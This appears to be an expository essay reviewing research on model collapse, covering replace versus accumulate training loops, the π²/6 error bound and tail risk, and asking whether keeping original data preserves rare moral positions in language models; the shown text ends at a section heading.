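# Does keeping the original data protect rare moral positions when language models train on their own outputs?

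## Training on model outputs, and what is meant by model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety in a generative model that learns from the outputs of earlier models. People publish some of the text generated by language models on the web, where developers collect training data, so each new model learns partly from what its predecessors wrote. Several research groups warned about this loop in 2023. In their experiments, the rarest parts of the human data tended to vanish first. Later work found that keeping the human data and adding the model outputs to it prevents the average error on human text from growing without limit.

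On many moral questions, nearly all texts written by people give one of a few answers, while another answer, with its own reasons, appears in one text out of hundreds or thousands. Whether the research shows that keeping the original data also protects that rare answer depends on what researchers measured when they reported that collapse had or had not occurred.

### Fitting, sampling and fitting again

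Training on model outputs alternates two steps, which *Context Collapse* (2026) calls fitting and sampling. A developer fits a first model to the original data, usually text written by people, and samples new text from that model. This synthetic text goes into the training set of a second model, whose samples go into the training set of a third, and so on. Each round of fitting and sampling is called a generation.

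Suppose 100 short texts discuss whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare her distress. Ninety answer no, nine answer yes, and one answers that the family should decide. Suppose also that the first model gives each answer a probability exactly equal to its share of the texts: 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

Test loss measures how well a model predicts original data that it did not train on. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Test loss is the average over all tokens, measured in nats. If each answer counts as a single token and fresh texts have the same mix of answers, a perfect model has a test loss of 0.36 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 1.43, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.43 equally likely options. Lower is better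 for both. The tail is the low-probability part of a distribution, here the family answer. The loss on that answer is 4.6 nats, and that loss has a weight of one in a hundred in the average.

Now the developer samples 100 texts from the model to train the next one. The expected number of family answers is one, but the chance of drawing none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. If that happens and the developer trains only on the new texts, which researchers call replace, the family answer is lost for good because the second model never learns to produce it. If the developer adds the new texts to the old and trains on all 200, which researchers call accumulate, the original family answer is still in the pool, and the second model can still learn it. In a variant called accumulate-subsample, the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size, so the family answer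 may be missing from one model's sample and return in a later one.

### Why the tails go first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) contains the best-known version of the claim about tails. It describes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. A rare moral position is at risk in the early stage, when the common answers may still look normal.

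They trace the process to three kinds of error that compound over the generations. Statistical approximation error, which they treat as the primary one, comes from finite samples, because an item may not appear in a given round's sample. Functional expressivity error comes from models that cannot represent the true distribution, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as biases in stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights. The perfect model in the dying patient example has only statistical error, which is enough to lose the family answer.

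Their argument for discrete distributions (lists of separate items, each with its own probability) generalises that example. Let M be the number of samples and q the probability of an item. The expected number of copies in the sample is Mq, which is less than one when q is below 1/M. The actual number varies by chance. An item with q = 1/M has roughly a 37% chance of missing the sample, and one with q = 3/M has about a 5% chance. Under replace, though, every generation repeats this risk, and an item that misses one sample is lost permanently. The chain can settle only when one item has all the probability, because until then each new sample can change the shares.

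An item with starting share q ends up as the only one left with probability q and disappears with probability 1 − q. This is because perfect copying followed by random sampling keeps its expected share at q, while its actual share must end at either 0 or 1. The family answer therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing, and even the majority answer has a 10% chance.

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the work, illustrates the effect of the cut-off with two distributions, one with much fatter tails than the other. Once everything with probability below 1/M drops out, the two histograms look the same, and nobody who has only the resampled data can tell which distribution it came from.

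For continuous data, a theorem in the *Nature* paper covers repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a sample by estimating its mean and variance, then drawing a new sample of the same size from the fitted curve. With probability one, the variance shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without bound. In the preprint's one-dimensional case, with original variance σ² and M samples per round, the expected squared distance is about nσ²/M after n generations.

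These results apply only to the replace setting. The paper's general form of the loop draws a proportion α of each new dataset from the newest model, β from the previous generation's data and γ from the original distribution, but the theory sets β and γ to zero. The first printed version gave the wrong pair of letters here, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Author Correction*. The preprint also includes simulations in which bell-curve data accumulate. The estimates still drift, though less, and when each model uses the whole pool, the variance of the estimates falls over time because the pool keeps growing.

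### The experiment on a language model

To test the effect on real text, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the already trained model, meaning they trained it further, on the original data. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset of the same size, on which they fine-tuned the next generation. They continued for nine generations of synthetic data and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

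Before any fine-tuning the model had a perplexity of 115 on the test text, and after fine-tuning on real data 34. In one setting the later generations trained for five epochs (full passes over the data) with no original data kept. In the other they trained for ten epochs, and each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, gives these values for the ninth generation:

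| Setting | Perplexity, original model | Perplexity, generation 9 | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No original data kept | 34 | 53 | 0.44 nats |
| 10% of original data kept | 34 | 37 | 0.08 nats |

The last column is calculated from the logarithms of the perplexities. Shumailov and colleagues report damage of 20 to 28 perplexity points in the first setting and minor damage in the second. The settings also differ in the number of epochs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of real text, but a small share of it seems to have prevented most of the loss in average performance.

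They also measured how probable the synthetic text was under the first model. Over the generations, highly probable sequences made up more and more of the text. A new tail also grew, of sequences that the first model would hardly ever produce. By the ninth generation, a prompt about the architecture of parish churches led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Such repetition is a common fault of language models, so they ran the experiment again with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled compared with the original run.

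The experiment is weaker evidence about rare content in the original data than the paper's abstract suggests. The team generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step. This is sharpened sampling, which favours likely text by design, so the shift towards probable sequences cannot be attributed to finite samples alone. The prompts came from the original text in every generation, which kept the loop closer to its source than a real web crawl would. Average perplexity covers all the test text together, and the histograms describe what the models wrote, so neither measurement can show whether the ninth generation still gave reasonable probability to the rarest sentences of wikitext2. The preprint reports only early signs of collapse for fine-tuned models.

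### One word, eight meanings

By 2025, papers disagreed about whether model collapse was a serious threat, partly because they defined the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions.

| | What counts as collapse | What one has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rapid, critical rise in average loss | Average loss |
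| 2 | Any rise in average loss compared with training on real data alone | Average loss |
| 3 | Average loss that grows without bound over the generations | Average loss |
| 4 | Variance that shrinks towards zero | Spread of the distribution |
| 5 | A change in the scaling law, the rule by which more data improves performance | Loss at different data sizes |
| 6 | Real clusters of data that vanish or blur into one another | Shape of the distribution |
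| 7 | Real tail data that disappear | Rare examples |
| 8 | Outputs that the real distribution would never contain | The model's own samples |

Two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same error curve because they defined collapse differently. In a 2023 study that Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image model on synthetic faces and saw its error double by the fifth generation and then level off. They called this collapse, in effect using definition 2. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose paper *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the main accumulation experiments, used definition 3 and took the same plateau as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

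Different definitions of model collapse can also track different changes within a single result. The squared distance in the bell-curve theorem has two parts, one from the means and one from the spreads. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that only the part from the means grows without limit, because the estimated mean drifts randomly. The tails do vanish in this model, but this adds only a bounded amount to the distance. Someone who measured only the distance would see that something had gone wrong but would probably misidentify the cause.

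Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, found a similar split with another method. He smoothed a sample from a distribution with several humps, drew new data from the smoothed curve, and repeated this up to 300 times. The humps merged into one. In several tests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, rose and then levelled off, while another, the Wasserstein distance, kept rising. In a test that began from a single bell curve the variance grew, so the result would not count as collapse under definition 4.

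Schaeffer and colleagues also reclassify the OPT experiment, in which perplexity rose and then plateaued. They argue that the model collapsed under definition 8 but not under definitions 3, 6 or 7. The plateau is good evidence against collapse under definition 3, at least over nine generations. Their conclusion about definition 7 seems premature, because nobody measured the loss on rare original text.

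### Average loss and tail risk

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk from tail risk. This distinction matters more than any other for rare moral positions. Population risk is the expected loss over all real data, E[ℓ(f(x))], where f is the model, ℓ is the loss and x is drawn from the real data distribution P. Test loss estimates it. Tail risk is the same expectation restricted to x in the tail of P. Schaeffer and colleagues write that population risk can hide specific failures, and that tail risk can reveal them while population risk stays level. In the example of the dying patient, halving the probability of the family answer raises tail risk by 0.69 nats and population risk by less than 0.01.

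The team expects that population risk will neither rise catastrophically nor diverge, because in practice real data are kept after a model is trained and synthetic data accumulate alongside them. They also expect some real tail data and some clusters to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much and how fast, and they note that the harm often falls on particular subgroups. They reached both judgements by weighing published results according to how well each set-up matched the way leading laboratories train their models. Experiments and proofs about accumulation support the first judgement. The second has much less support because, as far as the team knew in March 2025, nobody had connected the notions of collapse that do not rest on population risk to assumptions about how data propagate. Replacing old data with model outputs was known to destroy tails, but how tails fare when the data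 accumulate was an open question.

Their estimate of timescales is reassuring about total collapse but not about rare items. In the discrete model under replace, the expected number of generations before one item takes over is proportional to the number of samples per generation times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. They calculate that with something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse. A rare item such as the family answer, however, could disappear in the first round. For a moral position, the relevant sample size is also closer to the number of texts on that one question, which may be small even in an enormous corpus.

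Later work has moved away from average loss as the main measure. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that population risk gives limited guidance because it averages over many hypothetical runs of the loop, while a developer carries out only one. In a single run, diversity can vanish with probability one. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes language-model runs with 0, 10 and 100% real data, and measures perplexity, the entropy of the model's predictions and the variety of word sequences in its output. The last two measure general diversity, so a model could score well on them even after losing a particular answer to a particular question. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) acknowledges that collapse still has no agreed definition.

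Keeping the original data has become common advice. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) lists the forgetting of tails as one form of damage, and describes keeping some human data alongside generated data as a simple mitigation strategy. From these two statements, a reader might infer something about morality that the literature on collapse has not. The inference is that rare moral positions survive if data accumulate, because accumulation keeps the average loss on the original data bounded and the original data contain those positions.

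## What the accumulation results measured and proved

The evidence that accumulation keeps average error bounded consists of experiments on small generative models and proofs about simpler statistical ones. Nearly all the experiments compared models by average loss. Most of their evidence about rare content comes from incidental details.

### Small language models and children's stories

The main experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* used TinyStories, a collection of short stories with about 470 million tokens. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained four small language models on it from scratch: one with the GPT-2 architecture and 9 million parameters, and three with the Llama 2 architecture and 12, 42 and 125 million. Each first model went through the stories once. The team sampled a new collection of the same size from that model and either discarded the old data (replace) or added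 the new stories to everything gathered so far (accumulate). They then trained a new model on the result, starting from random weights. Shumailov and colleagues instead fine-tuned an already trained model in every generation of their OPT experiment.

The team sampled most of the synthetic stories at temperature 1.0, which uses the model's own probabilities. They also tried temperature 0.3, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities, so a word one tenth as probable as the most likely word becomes less than one two-thousandth as probable. The test losses, in nats per token, were as follows.

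| Model and setting | First model | Fourth model, accumulate | Fourth model, replace | Fourth model, replace with growing datasets | Tenth model, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, one fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| The same, three passes over the data | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | – | – |
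| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

Replacing the data raised the loss in every setting, while accumulating data lowered it slightly. For the GPT-2 model at temperature 1.0, perplexity rose from 6.2 to 18.4 over ten generations of replacement. At temperature 0.3, it reached about 19,000.

An accumulating pool grows, so its later models train on more text than later models under replacement. To control for this, the team ran a version of replacement in which each model trained on as much of the latest model's output as the accumulated pool would have held. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18, lower than under ordinary replacement but still well above the first model's 1.82. The amount of text therefore does not fully explain the benefit of accumulation, and the rest comes from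 keeping the older text, including the original stories.

Extra training probably explains why the loss fell under accumulation. A model trained for one pass over a fifth of the stories had a loss of 2.56. Adding three synthetic collections of the same size lowered it to 2.28, but training for three passes over the original fifth lowered it to 1.99, with less text processed in total. The accumulation runs show that synthetic stories did little harm to the average loss, but they are weak evidence that those stories taught the models anything new about the original ones.

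The runs at temperature 0.3 bear more directly on rare content. By the fourth model, three quarters of the stories in the pool were synthetic, and at this temperature the synthetic stories contained far too few unlikely continuations. Yet the test loss was 1.75, close to the 1.74 at temperature 1.0. Perhaps the original quarter of the pool was enough to teach the unlikely continuations, or perhaps they were so rare that their decline barely changed the average loss. Test loss alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not compute it separately for rare stories.

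The choice of TinyStories limits the experiment further. The team chose these stories, written at a kindergarten reading level, because even very small models can learn to write coherent ones, which made it practical to train many generations. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the original data were already model outputs, and any human view that those two models seldom expressed was rare or absent before the loop began. The held-out test stories came from the same source, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that a model has kept the arguments of a small moral minority.

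### Molecules, and faces without glasses

The team repeated the comparison with two other kinds of generative model. One was GeoDiff, which generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. They trained it on 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped when synthetic data was first introduced and then hardly rose, whereas the language models' loss had risen steadily.

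The face experiment used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 128, and rebuilds the image from them. To generate a new face, it draws the 128 numbers at random from a bell curve and turns them into an image. The original data came from CelebA, a collection of 200,000 face photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Each model trained for 100 epochs and then generated 163,000 new faces.

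Under replacement, the faces grew more alike until the model generated essentially a single face. Under accumulation, the test error still rose, but much more slowly, so the team claims only that accumulation slows collapse for this model. The generated faces also became less varied than those from a model trained only on the original photographs. They still differed in major features such as gender, but smaller details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

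In an appendix, Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe glasses and hats as appearing less often in the model's output, although the main text describes them as disappearing. When the team gave the same accumulated model test photographs of people with glasses or hats, it rebuilt them accurately, including the glasses and hats. The model could still represent these details but seldom produced them on its own. The team suggests that the details came to occupy a smaller region of the space of 128 numbers, so random draws landed there less often.

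Of the experiments' results, this one comes closest to showing a rare feature fading under accumulation, but the test error was badly suited to detecting it. It combines the mistakes in rebuilt photographs with a penalty on codes that stray from the bell curve. A model that rebuilds glasses well therefore scores well on photographs with glasses, even if it almost never generates them. The evidence of fading is also informal, because the team judged the faces by eye and did not count the glasses. The paper and its appendices include losses, sample texts and pictures, but no numerical measure of diversity for the stories, molecules or faces.

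*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* discusses an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues (2023), in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. That study used a different image model and a much smaller dataset. The fall seemed to happen only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already held. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the discrepancy between the two results for future work.

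### Why the error stays bounded

The proof in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* concerns linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of several input features by a weight and adding up the results. Let w* stand for the true weights, d for the number of features, T for the number of original examples and σ² for the variance of the random noise in the numbers to be predicted. A model fitted to the original examples has an average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

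σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The fitted model then produces new numbers for the same T sets of inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model trains on those. Let wₙ be the n-th fitted weights and eₙ the error that the n-th batch of noise would cause on its own.

Under replace, wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, so each model's error is its predecessor's error plus a new one. The squared errors add up on average because the noise is independent across batches. After n generations, the average squared error is n times that of the first model. Dohmatob and colleagues had proved this earlier.

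Under accumulate, the fit to the whole pool is the plain average of the fits to the separate batches, because all the batches share the same inputs. The n − 1 old batches have an average of wₙ₋₁. The new batch alone would give wₙ₋₁ + eₙ, but it makes up only one part in n of the pool. The result is

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Squaring eₙ/n gives a term that shrinks as 1/n², so the error after n generations is the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, for any number of generations.

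The team also analysed the version with growing, purely synthetic datasets. The n-th model trains on n batches, all from its immediate predecessor. More data make the new noise smaller, but its squared size shrinks only as 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n. The formulas give these multiples of the first model's error:

| Generation | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate |
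|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Most of the damage under accumulation comes early and persists through later generations. The bound is also relative to the first model, so if that model predicted poorly, later ones may have up to 1.645 times its error.

The sum converges because each generation adds little new noise, which can happen without the original data. If the purely synthetic datasets grew with the square of the generation number, the new squared errors would also shrink as 1/n², and the sum would have the same limit of π²/6 with no original data in the pool. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* proves more generally that estimates stay close to the truth if the training sets grow fast enough, and that harder estimation problems require faster growth. So a bound on the error does not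 by itself show that a model is still learning from particular original examples. This hardly matters in linear regression, where every example helps to estimate the same few weights, but it matters more for a moral position that only a handful of texts express.

### Beyond linear regression

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same constant appears in exponential families, a wide range of statistical models that includes the bell curve, the binomial distribution and the models behind logistic regression. The result holds for most standard methods of estimation. As the number of examples per generation goes to infinity, the random errors of all these models behave like the same simple process built from bell curves, so the sums from linear regression also apply to them.

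Relative efficiency compares how much data two methods need for the same accuracy. By this measure, a model trained on the accumulated pool is always at least as accurate as one trained on about 61% of the original data alone. If each generation's data replaces the previous data instead, efficiency falls to 1/n after n generations. The result also covers cross-entropy, the loss used for language models. Under accumulation, the expected gap between a model's test loss and the lowest achievable loss is at most π²/6 times the first model's gap.

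*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) describes this as a claim that the bound holds for all models, which goes further than the theorem. Dey and Donoho connect the theorem to language models because the last layer of a language model is a form of logistic regression. But that connection treats the features feeding into the last layer as fixed, whereas a language model learns them anew from each generation's data. Dey and Donoho tested logistic regression on four small tables of data, including Titanic passenger records, and on image features from four pretrained networks. In the image tests, the loss still rose under accumulation, but more slowly than under replacement.

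The theorem also assumes large samples. It describes what happens as the number of copies of every answer grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for an answer with only one or two copies. Random errors follow a bell curve closely when an answer appears hundreds of times in the original data, but in the example of the dying patient, the family answer appears only once in 100 texts.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, which they revised in 2025, took up three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse, and tested whether accumulation would prevent it there. The simplest was the repeated fitting of a bell curve. Under accumulate, the variance no longer shrinks to zero and the mean no longer drifts away without limit. If each generation adds n samples, the expected variance approaches the original variance σ² times

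sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

and the expected squared error of the mean approaches σ² times one minus that fraction. In the proof, generation t reduces the expected variance by a fraction 1/(nt²), so the reductions die away quickly enough for some variance to remain. With 10 samples per generation, 84% of the variance survives in the long run. With 100 samples the figure is 98.4%, and with 1,000 it is 99.8%. For large n, the squared error of the mean is again about π²/6 times what it was after the first fit.

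Here the team measured spread as well as error, and found that the spread persisted. But the mean and variance determine an entire bell curve, including its tails, so thousands of ordinary samples from the middle are enough to estimate both numbers and restore the tails. Common answers to a moral question do not restore a rare one in this way, because they do not contain the reasons for it.

The second setting, kernel density estimation, makes no such assumption about shape. It places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps to form a smooth curve. Kazdan and colleagues applied it to artificial two-dimensional patterns, such as circles and a pair of crescents, for 100 generations. The loss on held-out original points rose with replacement and stayed fairly steady with accumulation. With accumulation, it sometimes fell, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the original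 ones.

However, their appendix proves that accumulation does not prevent divergence if the bumps always have the same width. Each generation blurs the data a little more, and the blur grows without limit, though very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations. It stays bounded only if the bumps narrow fast enough as the pool grows, which careful users of the method would ensure anyway. Keeping the data is therefore sufficient in this case only with a suitable method of learning, although *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* could suggest that it is sufficient on its own. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise concludes from theoretical work by Barzilai and Shamir (2025) that, even under accumulation, avoiding collapse depends on technical conditions on the model.

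### Fine-tuning, and a fixed amount of training

In the third setting, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, far larger than the models trained on TinyStories. The original data were about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and responses released by Nvidia. Over ten generations, the test loss rose when synthetic responses replaced the earlier data and stayed low when they were added to it. Kazdan and colleagues treat HelpSteer2 as real data but do not say whether people or models wrote the responses, so this experiment, like the one with TinyStories, does not establish that accumulation preserves the variety of human writing. They also measured only the average loss over all the responses.

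Training on the entire pool takes more compute as the pool grows, so the team introduced accumulate-subsample and tested it in the three settings above and two more, linear regression and training from scratch on TinyStories. In all five, its loss ended up between those of the other two methods. The loss usually levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation.

Dey and Donoho could not derive a formula for accumulate-subsample, so they simulated a million runs of a simple estimation problem, each lasting 100 generations. The error seemed to level off above the π²/6 limit, but they could not tell whether it had converged or was still rising very slowly. Each original text also becomes less likely to be used in training with each generation. If every generation adds as many texts as there were at the start, a given original text has a one in ten chance of being used to train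 the tenth model and a one in a hundred chance for the hundredth.

Vu and colleagues argue that accumulate-subsample comes closest to real practice. They cite published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families, whose developers reused some earlier datasets and added new web text. For GPT-3, OpenAI reused web pages and books from the training data of earlier models. But the version that Vu and colleagues analyse gives the original data a constant share of every update, which protects those data better than random sampling from a growing pool would. Developers have published little about their training data since 2023, so it is hard to know which version describes current models.

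Vu and colleagues also consider several developers whose models train on one another's outputs. In their theory and experiments, a model can learn concepts missing from its own original data if another developer's private data contained them. The models also become more alike. A position missing from one developer's data could therefore reach its model through synthetic text, provided that another model still expressed it.

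Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of original examples or their proportion matters more. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model for only one generation on many mixtures of HelpSteer2 examples and synthetic responses. The number of original examples, suitably transformed, explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their proportion explained 34%.

With 1,024 or fewer original examples, adding some synthetic responses lowered the loss, and about a thousand worked best. With more than 1,024 original examples, adding synthetic responses almost always raised the loss. In this range, training on original examples alone could even give a lower loss than training on ten times as many original examples mixed with synthetic ones.

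The benefit in the scarce case may not extend to a developer who has only a few hundred original examples. The model that wrote the synthetic responses appears to have learned from all of HelpSteer2. If so, its responses added information from thousands of original examples to mixtures that nominally contained only a few hundred. It is also unclear what scarcity means for a rare moral position, because a dataset may be large enough overall that synthetic text harms the average result, yet contain few texts on one particular moral question.

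### The case against equal weights

The accumulation these teams studied treats every text in the pool alike, whether a person or the latest model wrote it. A later theoretical paper, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025), criticises this and points out that a model trained on the accumulated pool performs worse than one trained on the original data alone. All the synthetic data derive from one fixed original dataset, so they cannot contain more information than it did.

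He and colleagues then study a different loop, in which each model trains on new real data and on synthetic data from its predecessor, but on no older data. Synthetic data can help here because they carry information from earlier generations of real data. The paper proves that weighting real and synthetic examples equally is never optimal. When there are as many real examples as synthetic ones, the real data should receive a total weight of about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

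When estimating a single average, if using only the current real data gives an error of 1, equal weights reduce the long-run error to 0.67 and the best weights reduce it to 0.62. The choice of weights matters more when synthetic examples dominate. If they outnumber real ones by nine to one, equal weights give an error of 0.53 and the best weights give 0.28. To apply the best weights, a developer must be able to tell real examples from synthetic ones, and He and colleagues rely on watermarks and detection tools for that.

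*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues at Google, 2026) assumes that the learner cannot tell real data from synthetic. In each generation after the first, a proportion α of the new data is synthetic and the rest is real. If α is 1, no further real data arrive, and estimating an average from the pooled data gives a squared error up to the familiar π²/6 times that from the first batch alone, so adding synthetic data only makes the estimate worse. If at least half of the new data are real, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of generations. If more than half are synthetic, it falls more slowly. With nine synthetic examples in ten, halving it takes about 32 times as many generations.

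Dey and Donoho had anticipated part of this criticism. They called equal weighting a pessimistic approach, suitable for someone who cannot identify synthetic data, and built their theory to handle other weights too. Their π²/6 bound limits the damage from pooling data with equal weights, which is compatible with the later papers' finding that carefully chosen weights can do better.

A second result from Amin and colleagues is more troubling for rare content because it concerns a permanent mistake about a single rare case. A learner must find the threshold that separates two classes of points on a line. Nearly all the examples lie at −1 or +1, and a point at 0 appears with probability 1/n, where n is the number of examples per generation. If the first sample doesn't include that point, the learner has to guess its class and may be wrong.

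From then on, each new example of the rare point has the model's own wrong label with probability α and the true label otherwise. The learner follows the majority label in the pool. When α is above one half, wrong labels tend to accumulate faster than true ones, and the probability that they will outnumber the true labels forever is 2α − 1, or 80% when nine labels in ten are synthetic. The mistake can persist even though new true labels keep arriving and nobody deletes data.

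The average error hardly reflects this. With 100 examples per generation, getting the rare point wrong every time lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. But the argument depends on the first sample having missed the rare point. If the original data contain it, the learner classifies it correctly from the start, and the model's own labels then reinforce the right answer. The theorem therefore shows how accumulation can entrench a gap in the original data, but not that a model loses something those data contained.

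Amin and colleagues also give two methods that eventually correct the mistake at any level of contamination below 100%. The better one keeps a new label as reliable evidence only if it differs from what the previous model would have given, because such a label must come from the real world. It treats all other labels as uninformative. The method works because each point in their setting has exactly one true class. They leave open the case in which no rule available to the learner fits all the real labels, as happens when people give different answers to the same moral question.

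## What it means for a rare moral position to survive in a model

When people disagree about a moral question, researchers cannot score a model's answer as simply right or wrong. They can only check whether the model still gives the rare answer, how often, and in what form.

### Rare among the texts on one question

A moral position is an answer to a moral question together with the reasons for it. Its share is the fraction of texts on that question that express it, either in a dataset or in a model's samples. A position is rare if its share is small. There is no natural cut-off between rare positions and merely unpopular ones, but the family answer in the dying patient example, which one text in a hundred expresses, is clearly rare.

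A moral position is rare if it makes up a small share of the texts that address the same question. Few texts in a web crawl discuss whether it is wrong to farm octopuses, but if most of them oppose the farms, opposition is the common position. The share also depends on how finely someone divides the answers. Strict pacifists who appeal to scripture and those who appeal to the consequences of war give the same answer for different reasons, so a position with a share of 1% may be two positions with half a percent each.

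Surveys give a rough idea of which moral positions are rare. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports a May 2026 poll that asked Americans about 20 behaviours. According to the Miami Herald, 9% called cloning humans morally acceptable. The share of texts that take this view may differ, because the people who write about cloning are not a random sample of the public. The poll did not record people's reasons, so those 9% may hold several positions. It also reached only 1,001 adults, according to Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026), so a view held by 1% of the public would have had about ten supporters in the sample.

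The same answer can be rare in one population and common in another. In the poll, 41% of Americans called abortion morally wrong. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of academic philosophers in which 13.1% of those who answered the abortion question accepted or leaned towards the view that it is impermissible. The survey's question was narrower than the poll's, covering only first-trimester abortions without special circumstances, and only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Still, a model trained mainly on philosophy journals would probably start with a much lower share of anti-abortion answers than one trained on general web text.

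Public opinion also changes. In 2001, 13% of Americans told Gallup that suicide was morally acceptable, and the figure later rose to about a fifth. To find out whether training has made a position fade, researchers therefore need to compare the model with its original data, because comparing it with current opinion would mix the effects of training with changes in what people believe.

### Rare views in plain words

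A moral position can be rare even when the text expressing it is probable. Shumailov and colleagues looked for the tail by measuring the probability of whole word sequences, which depends mostly on phrasing. Suppose a model scores three replies to the question about the dying patient, each 41 tokens long. The first token of each reply gives the answer and the other 40 give reasons. With made-up but plausible losses, in nats, the replies compare as follows.

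| Reply | Loss on the first token | Loss on each later token | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor may not lie, in plain words | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 7.1 |
| The family should decide, in plain words | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.06 | 7.9 |
| The doctor may not lie, in odd words | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.90 | 50 |

Sorting these replies by perplexity would put the oddly worded majority view in the tail and the family answer next to the plain majority view. The example somewhat understates the family answer's perplexity, because a model will probably predict an argument it has seen only once less well than a familiar one. Some texts with rare positions will therefore land in the tail, but so will slang, misprints and bad translations of common views.

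The two kinds of tail overlap more for some positions than for others. Few texts defend the view that lying is never permissible, even to save a life, but "lying is always wrong" is an ordinary sentence, and a model is likely to assign every word of it a high probability. Textbooks often describe the view because Immanuel Kant held it, so many more texts mention it than defend it. Any measure of the view's share should therefore count texts that defend it separately from those that only describe it.

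Strict pacifism holds that no war is justified, even in self-defence. It shares most of its vocabulary with the much more common view that war is terrible and should be a last resort, and the difference may come down to a few words in a long text. Text defending antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, is closer to the high-perplexity tail because it often uses technical terms. But someone can also defend antinatalism in ordinary words, for example by writing that it is wrong to have children because every child will suffer.

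To follow a position from one generation to the next, researchers therefore have to label texts by what they argue. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a simple version of this, a prompt that asks a language model to mark each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", where "other" covers responses that are unrelated to the question or do not answer it. The family answer is neither a yes nor a no, so it would probably be marked "other" too, and the counts would not show whether it had disappeared. The labels also don't record the reasons a response gives for its position.

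*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses finer units, tracking the topics that responses raise about an issue and how much probability each receives. It also criticises earlier studies of coverage for not discussing which topics models leave out. This matters for rare positions because a model could drop one and pick up another while its overall coverage stayed the same.

### Five senses of survival

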